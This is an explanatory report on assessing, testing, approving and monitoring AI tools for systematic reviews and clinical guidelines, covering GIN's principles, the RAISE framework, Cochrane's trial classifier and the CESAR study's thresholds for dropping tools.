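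Readers trusted the two kinds of summary about equally. The trial did not show non-inferiority on reading level, because the confidence interval included the possibility that the AI-assisted text was up to 1.72 school grades harder, which exceeded the one-grade limit.

The trial had 453 readers but only three AI-assisted summaries, all of which experts found met the quality and safety standards. If one in ten summaries still contained a serious error after the checks, there would be a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of the three did. The participants were confident readers of English recruited online in the United States, according to ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025). The comprehension score measures whether people understood the text, which they can do even when a number in it is wrong.

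Unchecked AI summaries have a mixed record. In the 2023 study *The use of a large language models to create plain language summaries*, three of ten had major errors in the number of participants. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) found that assessors would submit ChatGPT's uncorrected text more often than the published version, 64% against 36%. But only 64% of assessments found that the AI text described the limitations of the evidence well enough, compared with 36% for the human text. Two of the researchers were the expert assessors, though they did not know who had written each summary.

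An institution can therefore use AI to draft these summaries if an expert checks every number and every statement of certainty against the review. Whether this saves time is unknown. Devane and colleagues call for a formal evaluation, and their five checks could take longer than writing a summary by hand.

### The Guidelines International Network's principles

The Guidelines International Network (GIN) connects more than 100 organisations that develop guidelines. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Principles for Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Guideline Enterprise*, set out its eight principles for AI. They deliberately leave out instructions for particular tools. A guideline group could put the principles into practice by answering questions such as these:

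| Principle | Question for the group |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Can a reader see which steps used AI, and how? |
| Preplanning | Did the group decide how to use AI before it saw the results? |
| Additionality | What does the tool add to the group's usual method? |
| Credibility | What evidence shows that it works for this task? |
| Ethics | Could it disadvantage some patients or expose confidential drafts? |
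| Accountability | Who answers for each output? |
| Compliance | Do the law, copyright and the organisation's rules allow this use? |
| Evaluation | How will the group find out whether the tool helped? |

The network expects groups to need structured reporting, people with AI expertise and dedicated funding. A panel of volunteers with a fixed budget may find the expertise and funding harder to provide than the reporting.

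GIN also plans an AI extension to the GIN–McMaster Guideline Development Checklist, a list of steps for producing a guideline. *Protocol for the Creation of the Guidelines International Network–McMaster Guideline Development Checklist* (Marques‐Cruz, Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A language model suggests items, and the working group revises them with the help of a scoping review, agrees on a list, tests it with users and seeks final approval. In April 2026, GIN's *About the Artificial Intelligence Working Group* still listed the extension as an aim. Until it appears, a group can add its AI plan to its methods document. Under MAGICapp's *Standards from GIN*, developers should already explain in that document how they meet GIN's minimum standards.

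### Planning, declaring and managing interests

The panel's plan should include the certainty thresholds as well as the AI details already in the review protocol. The panel approves the plan before the reviewers have results, because a threshold chosen afterwards can favour one answer. The plan should also cover members' own use of chatbots. A member who pastes a confidential draft into a public chatbot may break the panel's rules, and one who brings a chatbot's opinion to the meeting introduces unchecked evidence.

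Flemyng and colleagues require review authors to declare AI that suggested GRADE ratings, but a note in a published review may never reach the panel's meeting papers. A declaration at the front of the evidence summary solves this. An invented example:

RateTool 2.1 drafted certainty ratings for seven critical outcomes in March 2027, using thresholds the panel set in January. Two methodologists had already rated the same outcomes without seeing the draft. They disagreed with the tool on nine of 35 domain ratings and changed their own rating on two. Appendix 4 gives the reasons. AI did not draft the recommendation. One panel member owns shares in the tool's developer and took no part in choosing or checking the tool.

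Interests in the treatment matter at this stage, as well as interests in the tool. In a system like GUIDE, where experts can override certainty ratings, an expert paid by the drug's manufacturer could raise a rating from low to moderate, which could help turn a conditional recommendation into a strong one before the panel meets. People with such interests should not write the instructions, set the thresholds or settle disputed ratings. The log of overrides should name the person who made each one so that the chair can check for these interests.

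### A procedure for the panel chair

A chair who receives an AI-assisted summary can follow these steps, with help from the panel's methodologist.

1. A week or more before the meeting, ask for the AI declaration, the protocol, the log of changes to AI ratings, and evidence that the tool works on similar questions.
2. Compare the outcomes in the summary with those in the protocol. Look for missing harms first.
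3. For every critical outcome, trace the pooled result back to the trial with the most weight. Open the paper and check the treatment arm, direction, time point and numbers.
4. Read the reasons for each critical outcome's risk-of-bias and indirectness ratings. Check imprecision against the threshold the panel set.
5. Compare the wording with the ratings. If the certainty is low, "reduces" should be "may reduce".
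6. Decide whether the panel can use the summary, and record the decision.

The third step covers every critical outcome because, if one of seven were wrong, checking two at random would find it only 29% of the time. At ten minutes each, checking all seven takes 70 minutes.

| What the check finds | What the chair does |
|---|---|
| Wording stronger than the rating | Corrects it before the meeting |
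| A rating without a reason | Returns that outcome to the reviewers |
| A missing critical outcome, or a result with the wrong arm or direction | Returns the whole summary and asks for a recheck of all critical outcomes |
| No record of which tool was used or who checked it | Postpones the vote until the reviewers supply one |
| A disputed rating settled by someone with an interest in the treatment | Has an independent methodologist rate it again |

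A result taken from the wrong trial arm justifies returning everything, because the same instruction probably produced the other results. If the deadline can't move, the panel can vote on the questions that the error doesn't affect.

### Should people keep the value judgements?

Guyatt thinks current AI is far from able to weigh values, feasibility, costs and equity, though he allows that this may change. Better models would weaken that argument, but they would not remove the objection that people affected by a recommendation are entitled to know who made it, question that person's reasons and have the person replaced. Even a model that accurately predicts patients' preferences has no authority to decide whose preferences should prevail when patients disagree.

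There are also serious arguments against panels. Lin and colleagues cite typical update cycles of more than two years, and only two of their 15 outside experts agreed with the 2017 cataract recommendation. Experienced reviewers often disagree about risk of bias, and two panels with the same weak evidence can differ on whether to recommend anything. Specialists may also earn more when a guideline favours the procedures they perform. A model has no income that depends on its recommendations, and it can apply one stated threshold to every question.

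A model has no income, but it can still be biased. It has learned from papers and guidelines written by the same specialists, and whoever writes its instructions can steer it.

Leaving the vote to people also gives up little of the time that AI can save. In the cataract update done by people alone, screening, extraction and appraisal took 138 hours, while the committee needed three of the 23 days. If AI had prepared the evidence in about three hours and the same committee had then met for three days, the update would have taken less than a week.

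AI can help a panel be more consistent without voting on its decisions. After the panel has recorded a decision, a model can apply the panel's written rules to the same evidence and list every point where the decision departs from them. The panel then either changes its decision or publishes its reason for the exception. This check would not expose bias in the rules themselves, so patients and people without a financial interest need to help write them.

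## Assessing an AI tool before adopting it

A review team can rule out many AI tools by reading their documentation before testing them. RAISE 3 provides questions for this in its responsible handover framework, where "handover" means when a developer passes a tool to its users. Sense about Science's *Responsible Handover Framework* (2025) has the same name and nearly the same headings. Duckett reports in *Scientists publish handover script to guard against AI technology harm* that the charity developed it with partners in AI and data science for use in any sector. The charity's framework adds some useful questions, such as who will fix the tool if its performance drops and whether there is a rollback plan.

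The team should set its performance thresholds before reading a validation study, as Flemyng advises. Otherwise, it may persuade itself that whatever figure the study reports is good enough.

### Questions in the five domains

The table below condenses the questions that Flemyng and Lenkewitz give for each domain. Its third column lists the documents most likely to contain the answers.

| Domain | Questions | Documents | Sign of trouble |
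|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the developer define the task and the expected benefit? Do they match this review? Is there enough human oversight? | User guide, record of the model version and prompts | The developer offers the tool for "systematic reviews" without naming a task |
| Training and test data | Where did the records come from? Do they resemble this review's in subject, language and date? Did the developer keep training and test records apart? | Validation paper, published datasets | Nobody can say where the test records came from |
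| Validation and performance | Could someone repeat the validation from the published account? Do the results meet the team's threshold? Can performance change over time? | Evaluation protocol and report, release notes | The only evidence is an accuracy figure on the product page |
| Usability and skills | Can this team use the tool reliably? What will licences, training and staff time cost? | Manual, price list, support terms | Users have to write their own prompts without guidance |
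| Transparency and licensing | What may the company do with uploaded papers? Do its terms meet the team's legal duties? Who funds it? | Terms of use, privacy policy, statement of interests | The company may train its models on uploads, with no way to opt out |

Northeastern University Library suggests asking whether learning the tool will take longer than doing the task by hand. If a person can screen 600 abstracts in 10 hours, a tool that takes 12 hours to learn and test won't save time on one review, though it may over several.

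Licensing terms need a close reading. In one of three examples from Flemyng and Lenkewitz, the company gets a licence to exploit anything users submit. Another, for consumer services such as ChatGPT, allows the provider to train on users' content. Under the last, no third party may train AI on the content, but the quoted sentence does not rule out training by the company itself. The team also has to check that it may upload the papers because, as Gartlehner and colleagues point out, access to an article does not necessarily include permission to put it into an AI system.

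If the documents don't answer a question, the team should ask the developer. Flemyng reports that some developers published missing information after such enquiries.

### Proceed, proceed with mitigations, or stop

The framework leads to one of three decisions. A team can proceed if strong evidence supports the tool for the proposed use, the likely errors are no worse than moderate, and the limitations are manageable. It can proceed with mitigations if the tool is promising but the evidence has gaps, or if it carries moderate risks that the team can monitor. It should not proceed if the tool lacks validation for the proposed use, if the developer discloses too little for a meaningful assessment, or if the team cannot reduce the risks. The team can stop at any domain without completing the rest.

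In borderline cases, the team can ask whether it could fix the problem itself. If a developer tested its screening tool only on drug trials, a team reviewing surgery can run its own test on surgical trials. But testing won't change terms that let the company keep confidential papers, or create a record of decisions that the software doesn't log.

### A worked example: Cochrane's trial classifier

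RAISE 3 illustrates the framework with Cochrane's classifier for randomised trials. Most of the information needed to assess the classifier is in two public documents. Its developers describe it in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* (Thomas, McDonald and colleagues, 2021). *Cochrane Randomised Controlled Trials (RCT) Classifier*, published by NICE, records how NICE uses it.

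Suppose a team is reviewing a recent drug and will include only randomised trials. Its search returns 3,000 records, and the team expects about 20 eligible trials. It wants the classifier to discard records that do not report randomised trials.

The classifier uses a record's title and abstract to score how likely the record is to report a randomised trial. It does not check whether the trial tested the right drug, so people still have to screen the remaining records. This function matches NICE's task, because NICE uses the classifier only on searches designed to find randomised trials alone. Such searches are uncommon at NICE because it usually looks for systematic reviews too.

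**Training and test data.** The developers used a different dataset for each stage:

| Stage | Records | Source | Who supplied the answers |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Training | 280,620 | Embase, a medical database, 2014 to 2016 | Cochrane's volunteers |
| Setting the cut-off | 49,025 | Clinical Hedges, a collection built in 2000 and 2001 | Specialists who checked the full texts |
| Validation | 94,305 | Studies included in 4,296 Cochrane reviews | The reviews' authors |

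The training and validation data are separated much better than in most evaluations, though perhaps not completely. A trial published in 2015 could be in both sets, and Thomas and colleagues do not describe removing any overlap. They suggest better reporting as one reason the classifier missed fewer recent trials than old ones, but overlap could also have contributed. The training records were almost all in English.

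Cochrane's search specialists required at least 99% recall before accepting the classifier. It kept 43,783 of 44,007 included trials, or 99.5%, and the 224 it missed affected 178 reviews. However, this result leaves out 14,276 studies whose records had too little text, meaning an abstract shorter than 400 characters or a title shorter than 15. With those included, recall falls to 93.8%, so the 99.5% applies only if people screen all such records.

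The developers validated the classifier themselves. NICE also tested it on topics NICE had already completed, but its public record does not include the results. That record describes version 2 as calibrated to at least 98.5% recall, slightly below the 99% in the paper, so the team should check which version and cut-off its software uses.

**Usability and skills.** NICE requires no special training, because the classifier is an option in its review software and the manual explains it. Cochrane's step-by-step guide shows users how to find the records they must still screen by hand.

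The tool's source code is public. NICE sends only titles and abstracts to University College London, which runs the model and discards the data after scoring. The university does not routinely rebuild the model, so its output should stay stable.

In 2018 the classifier removed 41% of the records in Cochrane's own workflow. Removing the same share of the team's 3,000 records would eliminate 1,230, saving two screeners a combined 41 hours at one minute per decision. If each of the 20 trials has a 0.5% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one is about 10% (1 − 0.995²⁰). The team may still find a lost trial through reference lists or trial registries. It decides to proceed, with people screening the records that have too little text for the classifier.

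The team could reach a different decision about the same classifier for another review. If many of that review's trials date from the 1980s or have abstracts in Chinese, the team should proceed with mitigations, such as having people read a sample of the discarded records. If the review also includes cohort studies, which follow patients without randomising them, the team should not use the classifier to exclude records, because it would discard many of those studies by design.

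### Each function needs its own assessment

Two institutions can use the same model but give reviewers different roles. NICE's software hides the classifier's score and automatically excludes records that score below 0.244. Covidence's AI feature tags records "Possible RCT" or "Not RCT" and lets reviewers filter the list. Automatic exclusion needs stronger evidence because reviewers may never see a trial that is wrongly excluded, whereas a wrongly tagged trial stays on the list, where they can still find it.

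RAISE 3, as quoted by Cochrane, states that "each AI system requires a separate assessment". This is especially important for platforms that combine several systems, because the evidence can differ by function. Nested Knowledge, for example, cites a conference poster for its AI search, with recall of at least 75%, while its screening feature kept 97.7% of relevant records in a test led by the company's chief executive. If a review used both features and search recall was 75%, it would find about 73% of the relevant studies (0.75 × 0.977). It would therefore miss more than one study in four, while a buyer who had read only the screening result would expect to miss about one in 40.

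### Why writing prompts counts as building a tool

RAISE 2, the paper on building and evaluating tools, states that "writing prompts for a language model is building an AI tool". The prompt largely defines the task for a general-purpose language model, as labelled examples do for a classifier, so two teams that give the same model different prompts have in effect built different screening tools. *Compiling Prompts, Not Crafting Them* (2025) warns that small changes in wording can significantly alter a model's output, and that a model update can break a prompt that used to work. A published sensitivity therefore applies to a particular prompt and model version.

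A review team that writes its own prompts takes on a developer's duties. It has to define the task, test the prompt on records that were not used to write it, and save the exact wording and model version. Cochrane's November 2026 webinar, *Building and evaluating AI tools*, therefore covered review teams as well as companies.

Suppose the team knows of 80 relevant records from an earlier review. It could use 20 to refine the prompt, then lock it and test it on the other 60. If the model keeps all 60, the team can be 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 95% on similar records. If the model misses two and the team rewrites the prompt to catch them, those 60 records become development data, and the team needs new ones for the next test.

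### How leaked answers raise scores

Data leakage means a tool, or the person tuning it, had access to the test answers before the test. Flemyng and Lenkewitz compare it to an exam in which one medical student scores 95% after seeing a leaked copy and another scores 68% without cheating. The first student may still know more, but that score isn't evidence of it.

Leakage can occur when prompts are tuned on the test records or when a model's training data includes published reviews. It can also occur when one report of a trial is in the development data and another is in the test data, so it is safer to split the data by whole reviews than by individual records.

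If the tool gets every leaked item right, the effect on the score is

apparent miss rate = true miss rate × (1 − share of test items leaked)

Suppose a tool misses 10% of relevant studies in new reviews, and 60% of the relevant studies in its test had leaked into the model's training data. If the tool finds all the leaked studies, its apparent miss rate is 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%. It scores 96% and passes a 95% threshold, although its true sensitivity is 90%. This is the worst case, because a model may have been trained on a review without retaining its decisions.

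An assessor usually can't measure how much of the test data leaked into the tool's training or development, but can ask the developer when it last changed the prompts, when it first ran the test records, and whether the test reviews were published after the model's training ended. Thomas and Hair list contamination as a particular concern for data extraction. A finished but unpublished review makes a good test for both extraction and screening, as does the newest batch of records in a living review.

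### How Cochrane chose two tools from 48 proposals

Cochrane applied the framework on a larger scale when it chose tools for its 2026 study of AI in review updates. Cochrane describes the process:

| Stage | Tools remaining | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| Open call | 48 | Developers' proposals |
| Initial screening by staff | 18 | Work on screening or extraction, already available and evaluated in some form, affordable if use expanded |
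| Scoring by staff | 9 | Four weighted criteria |
| Discussion by seven advisers | 7 | Two removed for lack of public evaluations |
| Independent ranking by the advisers | 2 | Laser AI and Nested Knowledge selected, five kept in reserve |

The four scoring criteria were:

- alignment with RAISE, assessed with the handover framework (double weight)
- evaluation standards and validation (double weight)
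- usability and fit with Cochrane's methods and workflow
- the developer's commitment to training, support and working with other software

If staff scored every criterion on the same scale, the first two made up two-thirds of the total. A well-documented tool that was awkward to use could therefore outscore a convenient one with weak evidence.

Cochrane based its final choice on the tools' scores for several criteria and its advisers' judgement. Gartlehner lists the nine tools' scores for one criterion, alignment with RAISE. Nested Knowledge scored highest, with 8 out of 10. Cochrane also selected Laser AI, which scored 6, over otto-SR, Loon Lens, Elicit and ASReview, which each scored 7. Cochrane preferred tools that handle both screening and extraction, so that authors would not have to learn several. It had hoped to favour open-source tools, but only one reached the final seven, and that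 one could not extract data.

Cochrane counted several things against a tool regardless of its accuracy. It did not shortlist tools whose developers would share validation studies only under a non-disclosure agreement. It excluded developers who did not show that they met legal and ethical requirements, for example because they trained their systems on uploaded content. It gave lower priority to tools that left authors to write prompts without enough support, because a developer's results with expert prompts may not hold for ordinary users.

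Cochrane also excluded agents that carry out several tasks without human oversight, because it wanted users to know about every automated decision and be able to override it. If an agent searches, screens and extracts in one run, an early mistake can affect every later step before anyone can correct it, and the review authors would have to answer for decisions they never saw. The exclusion was based on the agents' design, since nobody had compared them with the other candidates. As a result, the study won't show whether such an agent could complete a whole review well enough, although it does test full automation of single tasks.

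Cochrane states that selecting Laser AI and Nested Knowledge was not an endorsement, and it tells authors to apply RAISE to them as they would to any other tool. It judged the proposals on information from the developers and had not yet tested the tools in real use. It also paid both developers a minimum contribution so that it could run the study under binding contracts on matters such as data protection. A selected vendor can fairly advertise that its proposal compared well with others. The study itself has to address how accurate the two tools are in Cochrane reviews and whether the evaluators' interests affect the results.

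### Developers' evaluations and the cost of independent ones

Most of the evidence available for such an assessment comes from developers, who benefit from favorable results. When Cochrane announced the study, it noted that existing evaluations often rely on developers' own studies and that many have methodological limitations, according to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane launches adaptive platform study to evaluate AI tools for evidence synthesis*. A developer can choose topics that suit its tool, stop tuning when the score looks good, and leave disappointing results unpublished. Flemyng therefore lists performance claims based only on developer-led studies as a reason not to proceed.

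Strictly applied, a requirement to evaluate every AI tool before adopting it would rule out many tools for years. According to Gartlehner, Cochrane's study starts with two tools and needs 10 to 15 review updates and six to eight months. Testing all 18 tools that passed the initial screening, two at a time, would take four and a half to six years. By then, the developers would have replaced most of the versions tested.

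A developer's study is more useful if outsiders can check it. The trial classifier's developers led its validation, but Cochrane's specialists set the required recall, other people had labelled the data, and anyone can inspect the code. An AI company could come close to that standard by publishing its test records, prompts, model version and every wrong decision. An outside methodologist could then repeat the test in days.

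An institution can also run the tool on reviews it has already finished, as NICE did. If a finished review has 3,000 records and the tool disagrees with the reviewers on 150 of them, rechecking those at five minutes each takes 12.5 hours. If the tool is a language model, the institution should use reviews it has not yet published, because the model may have been trained on published ones. It can share the result with all its teams, so that each team only has to check whether its own review differs from the tested ones in subject, language or type of study.

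The amount of independent evidence a tool needs depends on what it will do. A developer's study is enough to justify trying a tool that suggests search terms, because the search specialist sees every suggestion. If a tool will exclude studies without anyone reading them, the developer's study justifies only testing it, and someone with no stake in the product should run the test before any review relies on the exclusions.

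## Testing a tool in live reviews and deciding whether to keep it

A promising tool can still perform badly in a live review, where the users did not build it and may still be debating the criteria. Cochrane is testing two tools in its Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods (CESAR), a study within a review, which is a methods experiment run inside ongoing reviews. Three CESAR researchers, Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), explain the need for it in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* with a survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool for reviews. Many had stopped using tools, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well a given tool performed.

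CESAR had not reported results by 16 September 2026, when Cochrane (2026) announced that the protocol had been published and findings were expected later that year. The University for Continuing Education Krems, where lead investigator Gerald Gartlehner works, lists the project as running from 5 March to 30 November. Until the findings appear, other institutions can use CESAR's methods but cannot cite it as evidence for either tool.

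### How CESAR compares tools with people

CESAR's design comes from the adaptive platform trials that tested treatments during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such a trial compares several treatments with one shared control group, drops those that do badly and adds new ones without starting again. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools and the control is the conventional process, which Gartlehner and colleagues describe in the protocol as two trained researchers completing each step independently.

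Gartlehner plans to use 10 to 15 updates of existing Cochrane reviews. The study assigns a tool to each update by block randomisation, which keeps the number of updates per tool balanced. In a block of two, for example, the study could randomly assign Laser AI to one update and Nested Knowledge to the other, so nobody can choose the easier review for a favoured tool. The study covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, and compares people working alone, people working with the tool and the tool working alone. Two author teams were to pilot the protocol before others joined.

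Comparing AI-assisted and fully automated screening with the same set of human decisions saves a lot of work. In the earlier example of 5,000 abstracts, conventional screening takes 10,500 human decisions, which the researchers can use for both comparisons. A replacement tool could later run on the same records by itself, but an AI-assisted test would need people who had not already screened them.

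Comparing a tool with fully manual assessment can be hard in a live review. In *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (2022), researchers intended to make this comparison for RobotReviewer in two live reviews, but neither project leader wanted the manual arm. The researchers compared two automated procedures instead.

CESAR also measures the time from starting a task to having a verified output, and how usable people find each tool. The researchers run each fully automated task ten times in one day and compare recall to measure stability. Average recall does not show which studies a tool is likely to miss. A tool that finds 56 of 60 relevant studies in every run may miss the same four each time, or a different four. If the misses differ, a team can recover most of them by keeping any study that at least one run kept. Ten runs in one day do not measure the effect of a change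 the supplier makes to the model a month later.

The researchers will then trace errors through to the meta-analyses and certainty ratings. In an interview published by Cochrane, Gartlehner slightly overstates CESAR's novelty by calling it the first study to try to quantify how errors affect a review's findings. Fletcher and Stevenson had already measured how missing studies change conclusions about diagnostic tests, but they simulated early stopping and did not follow AI errors through live reviews.

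A tool could fail when it works alone and still be worth using with a reviewer, so a poor result for full automation will need careful reading. In slides published by the National Academies, Laser AI's developer describes the product as "not positioned as a fully automated reviewer" and expects a person to make the final decisions.

### The rules for dropping a tool

CESAR has two boundaries for each measure, and crossing either is enough to stop a tool. The futility boundary applies to the estimate itself. The other applies to a confidence limit and is used to check whether the tool could plausibly reach the researchers' target performance. Flemyng published the boundary values in June 2026. Gartlehner's slides from April had different values for extraction.

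| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if the most favourable confidence limit is | April values |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Screening sensitivity | Below 80% | Below 95% | Same |
| Specificity, full-text screening only | Below 50% | Below 60% | Same |
| Extraction sensitivity | Below 92% | Below 97% | 90% and 98% |
| Items with major errors | Above 3% | Above 2% | 3% and 2.5% |
| System Usability Scale, from 0 to 100 | Below 57 | Below 75 | Same |

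Flemyng does not explain the changes. A team adopting these thresholds should take them from the protocol in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* and cite the version, because a tool could pass under one version and fail under the other.

#### Two tools and 60 relevant studies

Suppose two tools each screen records that include 60 relevant studies. Tool A finds 56 of them, a sensitivity of 93%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. The estimate is above 80% and the upper limit is above 95%, so the researchers keep Tool A. Tool B finds 50, a sensitivity of 83%, with an interval of 72% to 91%. Its estimate is also above 80%, but its upper limit is below 95%, so the researchers drop it.

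The results do not establish that Tool A's sensitivity is 95%. Its interval includes 95% but also 85%, and at 85% it would miss nine of every 60 relevant studies. By the method used earlier for screening tests, a tool has to find all 60 of 60 relevant studies to show a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

The dropping rule rejects a tool only if the data rule out good performance. Certifying a tool requires data that rule out bad performance, so a certifying rule has to use the lower confidence limit. With 60 relevant studies, CESAR's rule keeps any tool that finds at least 54 of them. The table shows how the two rules' decisions differ for the same tools.

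| True sensitivity | Chance of finding at least 54 and staying | Chance of finding all 60 and being certified at 95% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 3% | Less than 0.1% |
| 85% | 18% | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 61% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 97% | 5% |
| 98% | More than 99% | 30% |

A tool that misses one relevant study in ten therefore has a 61% chance of being kept. That is acceptable in an experiment where people also do all the work, because dropping a promising tool early would prevent them from learning more about it. But being kept would be a poor basis for letting the tool exclude studies on its own. The certifying rule rejects most good tools, so an institution that wants to certify one needs several hundred relevant records.

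CESAR calls its second boundary a "non-inferiority margin", which can mislead readers. In most non-inferiority trials, including the trial of plain-language summaries described earlier, a new method passes only if the unfavourable end of its interval is within the margin. In CESAR, a tool stays in the study if the favourable end reaches the margin. The supplier of such a tool could truthfully report that it had "met the non-inferiority margin", and a buyer could mistake this for proof of 95% sensitivity.

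Interim analyses add the risk that a tool fails by chance. With 20 relevant studies, three misses are enough to cross the boundary, and a tool with a true sensitivity of 95% has about an 8% chance of missing three or more. Repeating the analysis raises the chance that the tool fails at least once. An institution that copies the rule should set a minimum number of relevant studies before the first analysis.

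#### Large samples and the limit for errors

Sixty relevant studies is a small sample, but a single review can have 1,000 data items. With that many, the confidence interval is narrow and the second boundary becomes much stricter. Under the June values, a tool has to extract at least 960 of the 1,000 items correctly for the upper limit of its interval to reach 97%. Under the April values, it needs 972. The 92% boundary no longer matters, because any tool that fails it also fails the second one.

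People might also fall short of CESAR's 92% sensitivity boundary. In the 2025 extraction study, both arms had a sensitivity below 90%. CESAR may measure sensitivity differently, and its human arm uses two independent extractors, who should miss less. Even so, if the human arm also scores below the boundary, it would be hard to justify dropping a tool for the same score.

The boundary for major errors has a further problem. The column heading in both published tables refers to the upper confidence limit for every measure. For sensitivity, the upper limit is the optimistic one. For errors it is the pessimistic one, because fewer errors are better. The choice makes a large difference to a test of 1,000 items with a 2% boundary:

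| Limit used | Major errors a tool can make and stay |
|---|---:|
| Lower limit, the optimistic one | 28 |
| Upper limit, the pessimistic one | 11 |

Flemyng explains the boundary as a test of whether "even the most optimistic estimate" can reach the target, which points to the lower limit. If the heading were read literally, this one row would become a certifying rule, and a team would drop a tool that made 20 major errors in 1,000 items, exactly the target rate. A team adapting the table should confirm the limit in the protocol and name it in its own plan. Errors also cluster within papers, so the real uncertainty is larger than calculated here.

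### Thresholds based on what users expect

The sensitivity thresholds come largely from a survey open to anyone with an interest or experience in the field. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) reports 92 responses, collected between 3 June and 2 July 2025. CESAR's researchers set the lower threshold for screening sensitivity at the 25th percentile of responses (80%) and the upper threshold at the 75th (95%). This means about three-quarters of respondents expected more than 80%, and about three-quarters expected less than 95%. The researchers based the limits for major errors on the 2025 extraction study, and the usability scores on a textbook about measuring user experience.

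The open survey's respondents were self-selected, and some were unsure what precision and recall meant in context. They also seem to have held AI to a higher standard. The survey's summary figures for search precision ranged from 75% to 80% with AI and from 70% to 72.5% for people alone.

A larger problem is that the survey measured people's expectations rather than the harm errors cause. Respondents supported AI as long as its errors did not affect a review's findings, but no recall threshold can guarantee that. In the earlier heart-attack example, the same 80% recall gave very different results depending on which trial was missing. CESAR's analysis of downstream errors may be more useful than the survey for setting future thresholds.

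Human performance is a better starting point. In the 2020 screening trial, a single person had a sensitivity of 86.6% and a pair had 97.5%. A tool that replaces one of two screeners should at least match the single person, and a tool that screens alone should match the pair. CESAR's lower boundary of 80% would let a tool continue even if its estimated sensitivity was below a single person's. Still, the survey gave the researchers thresholds they could publish in advance when the field had agreed on none, which is far better than deciding what is good enough after seeing the scores.

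### A small study with declared interests

Gartlehner describes the reviews as a convenience sample and the analysis as exploratory and descriptive. Author teams that agree to take part may be more enthusiastic about AI, or better at using it, than others. Updates are also easier than new reviews in one respect, because the earlier version has already settled many eligibility questions.

An update may add only a few studies. If 15 updates each add four eligible studies and each update tests only one of the two tools, each tool is tested on about 30 of the 60 studies. Even if a tool found all 30, that would show only that its sensitivity is probably at least about 90%. Pooling the reviews can also hide uneven performance. Tool A's four misses could all come from one review with ten relevant studies, where its recall would be 60%. The results should therefore give the number of relevant studies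 found and missed in each review.

Gartlehner also works for RTI International, which has a partnership with Nested Knowledge and bought equity in the company in 2024. He declares this and states that he has no personal financial or other relationship with either developer and does not use their tools in his own reviews. Protocol co-author James Thomas has a different interest, because he designed EPPI-Reviewer, which competes with both tools.

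These interests matter most where somebody has to use judgement. Suppose adjudicators find 31 major errors in 1,000 items. The rate is 3.1%, so the tool is removed. If they regrade three errors as moderate, the rate is 2.8% and, under the lower-limit reading, the tool can stay. In a public comment on the preprint, Vanessa Bertolucci asked whether fixed criteria or a monitoring committee would decide which tools to remove. The June table sets a fixed rule, but it doesn't protect against these interests if the person grading the errors knows which tool made them.

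The disclosure lets readers look for such problems but does not prevent them. An institution running a similar study should hide the tool's name from the people who grade errors, keep anyone with a stake in a tool out of the decision to drop it, and publish each disputed item with its grade so that outsiders could reapply the rule and see whether they reach the same decision.

### From a test result to an approval

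Certification is a formal institutional decision that a named tool may be used for a named task on stated evidence. Neither selection for CESAR nor survival in it amounts to that. The approval should state the context of use, meaning the exact task, setting and role for which the evidence holds. An invented example:

> ScreenTool 4.1, using language model M7 and prompt set 12, is approved to exclude records based on their titles and abstracts in updates of drug reviews where at least 20 eligible trials are expected. People screen every record it marks as uncertain. In nine unpublished reviews, it kept 294 of 300 relevant records. The head of methods is responsible for this approval, which ends in February 2028 or when the model, prompts or settings change.

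A team would need separate approval to use the same tool in a review of surgical techniques or to extract data. The minimum of 20 expected trials excludes questions that rest on two or three studies.

#### Fixing the version

A supplier can replace the language model behind ScreenTool 4.1, or edit its prompts, without changing the product number, so the number alone doesn't identify what the institution tested. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of any such change and, if possible, to keep the approved version available until current reviews are finished.

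If the supplier withdraws a version of the tool halfway through a review, the team should run the new version on all the records, including those the old one screened. People then decide every record on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 150 of 5,000 abstracts, checking those takes two and a half hours at a minute each. This protects against a change in the tool's behaviour, but it does not test the new version, because both versions may miss the same studies.

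#### Retesting after an update

An institution can keep a locked set of records with known answers and run every new version of the tool on it. Suppose the set contains 300 relevant records, as in the invented approval. A version can miss at most eight of them and still show at least 95% sensitivity with 95% confidence. If the old version missed six and the new one misses 12, the tool no longer meets that standard.

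The new version's measured sensitivity is 96%, so it would stay in use under CESAR's rule. The evidence that it is worse than the old version is weak. If it found four studies that the old version missed and missed ten that the old version found, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time even if the two were equally sensitive. But the institution approved the tool because testing had shown that its sensitivity was at least 95%, and the new version's result isn't strong enough to show that. The approval should lapse until further testing does. Otherwise, the tool could become much worse through a series of declines, each too small to be statistically significant.

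A retest takes little human time because the institution already knows the answers. The institution has to keep the test set private to prevent leakage. Adding records from recently finished reviews keeps the set close to current topics and reporting styles.

If people check the tool's output, the institution should respond to a major change by retesting the tool alone and repeating the planted-error test with reviewers using the new version. A new model may make fewer mistakes but write more convincing explanations, so reviewers may accept more of the mistakes it does make.

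#### Keeping a log

To trace a fault later, the institution needs to know what the tool did with each record. The log should contain:

- the record or file the tool received, and when
- the product, model and prompt versions, with any settings
- the complete output, including the reason or quotation
- the reviewer's own decision, the final decision and who made it

General-purpose chatbots are a poor choice for live reviews. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* notes that they often lack audit trails and screening decisions that others can replicate. A team can save prompts and answers by hand, but they would have to do so for thousands of records without missing any. The institution should keep its own copy of the tool's log, because it may need the log most after the supplier has closed or during a dispute with the supplier.

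#### When to suspend a tool

Approval requires strong evidence that a tool works. Suspension should require much less evidence that something is wrong, because people can take over while the institution investigates. It could adopt triggers such as these:

| What happens | What the institution does |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, prompts or settings | Suspends the new version until it passes the locked test |
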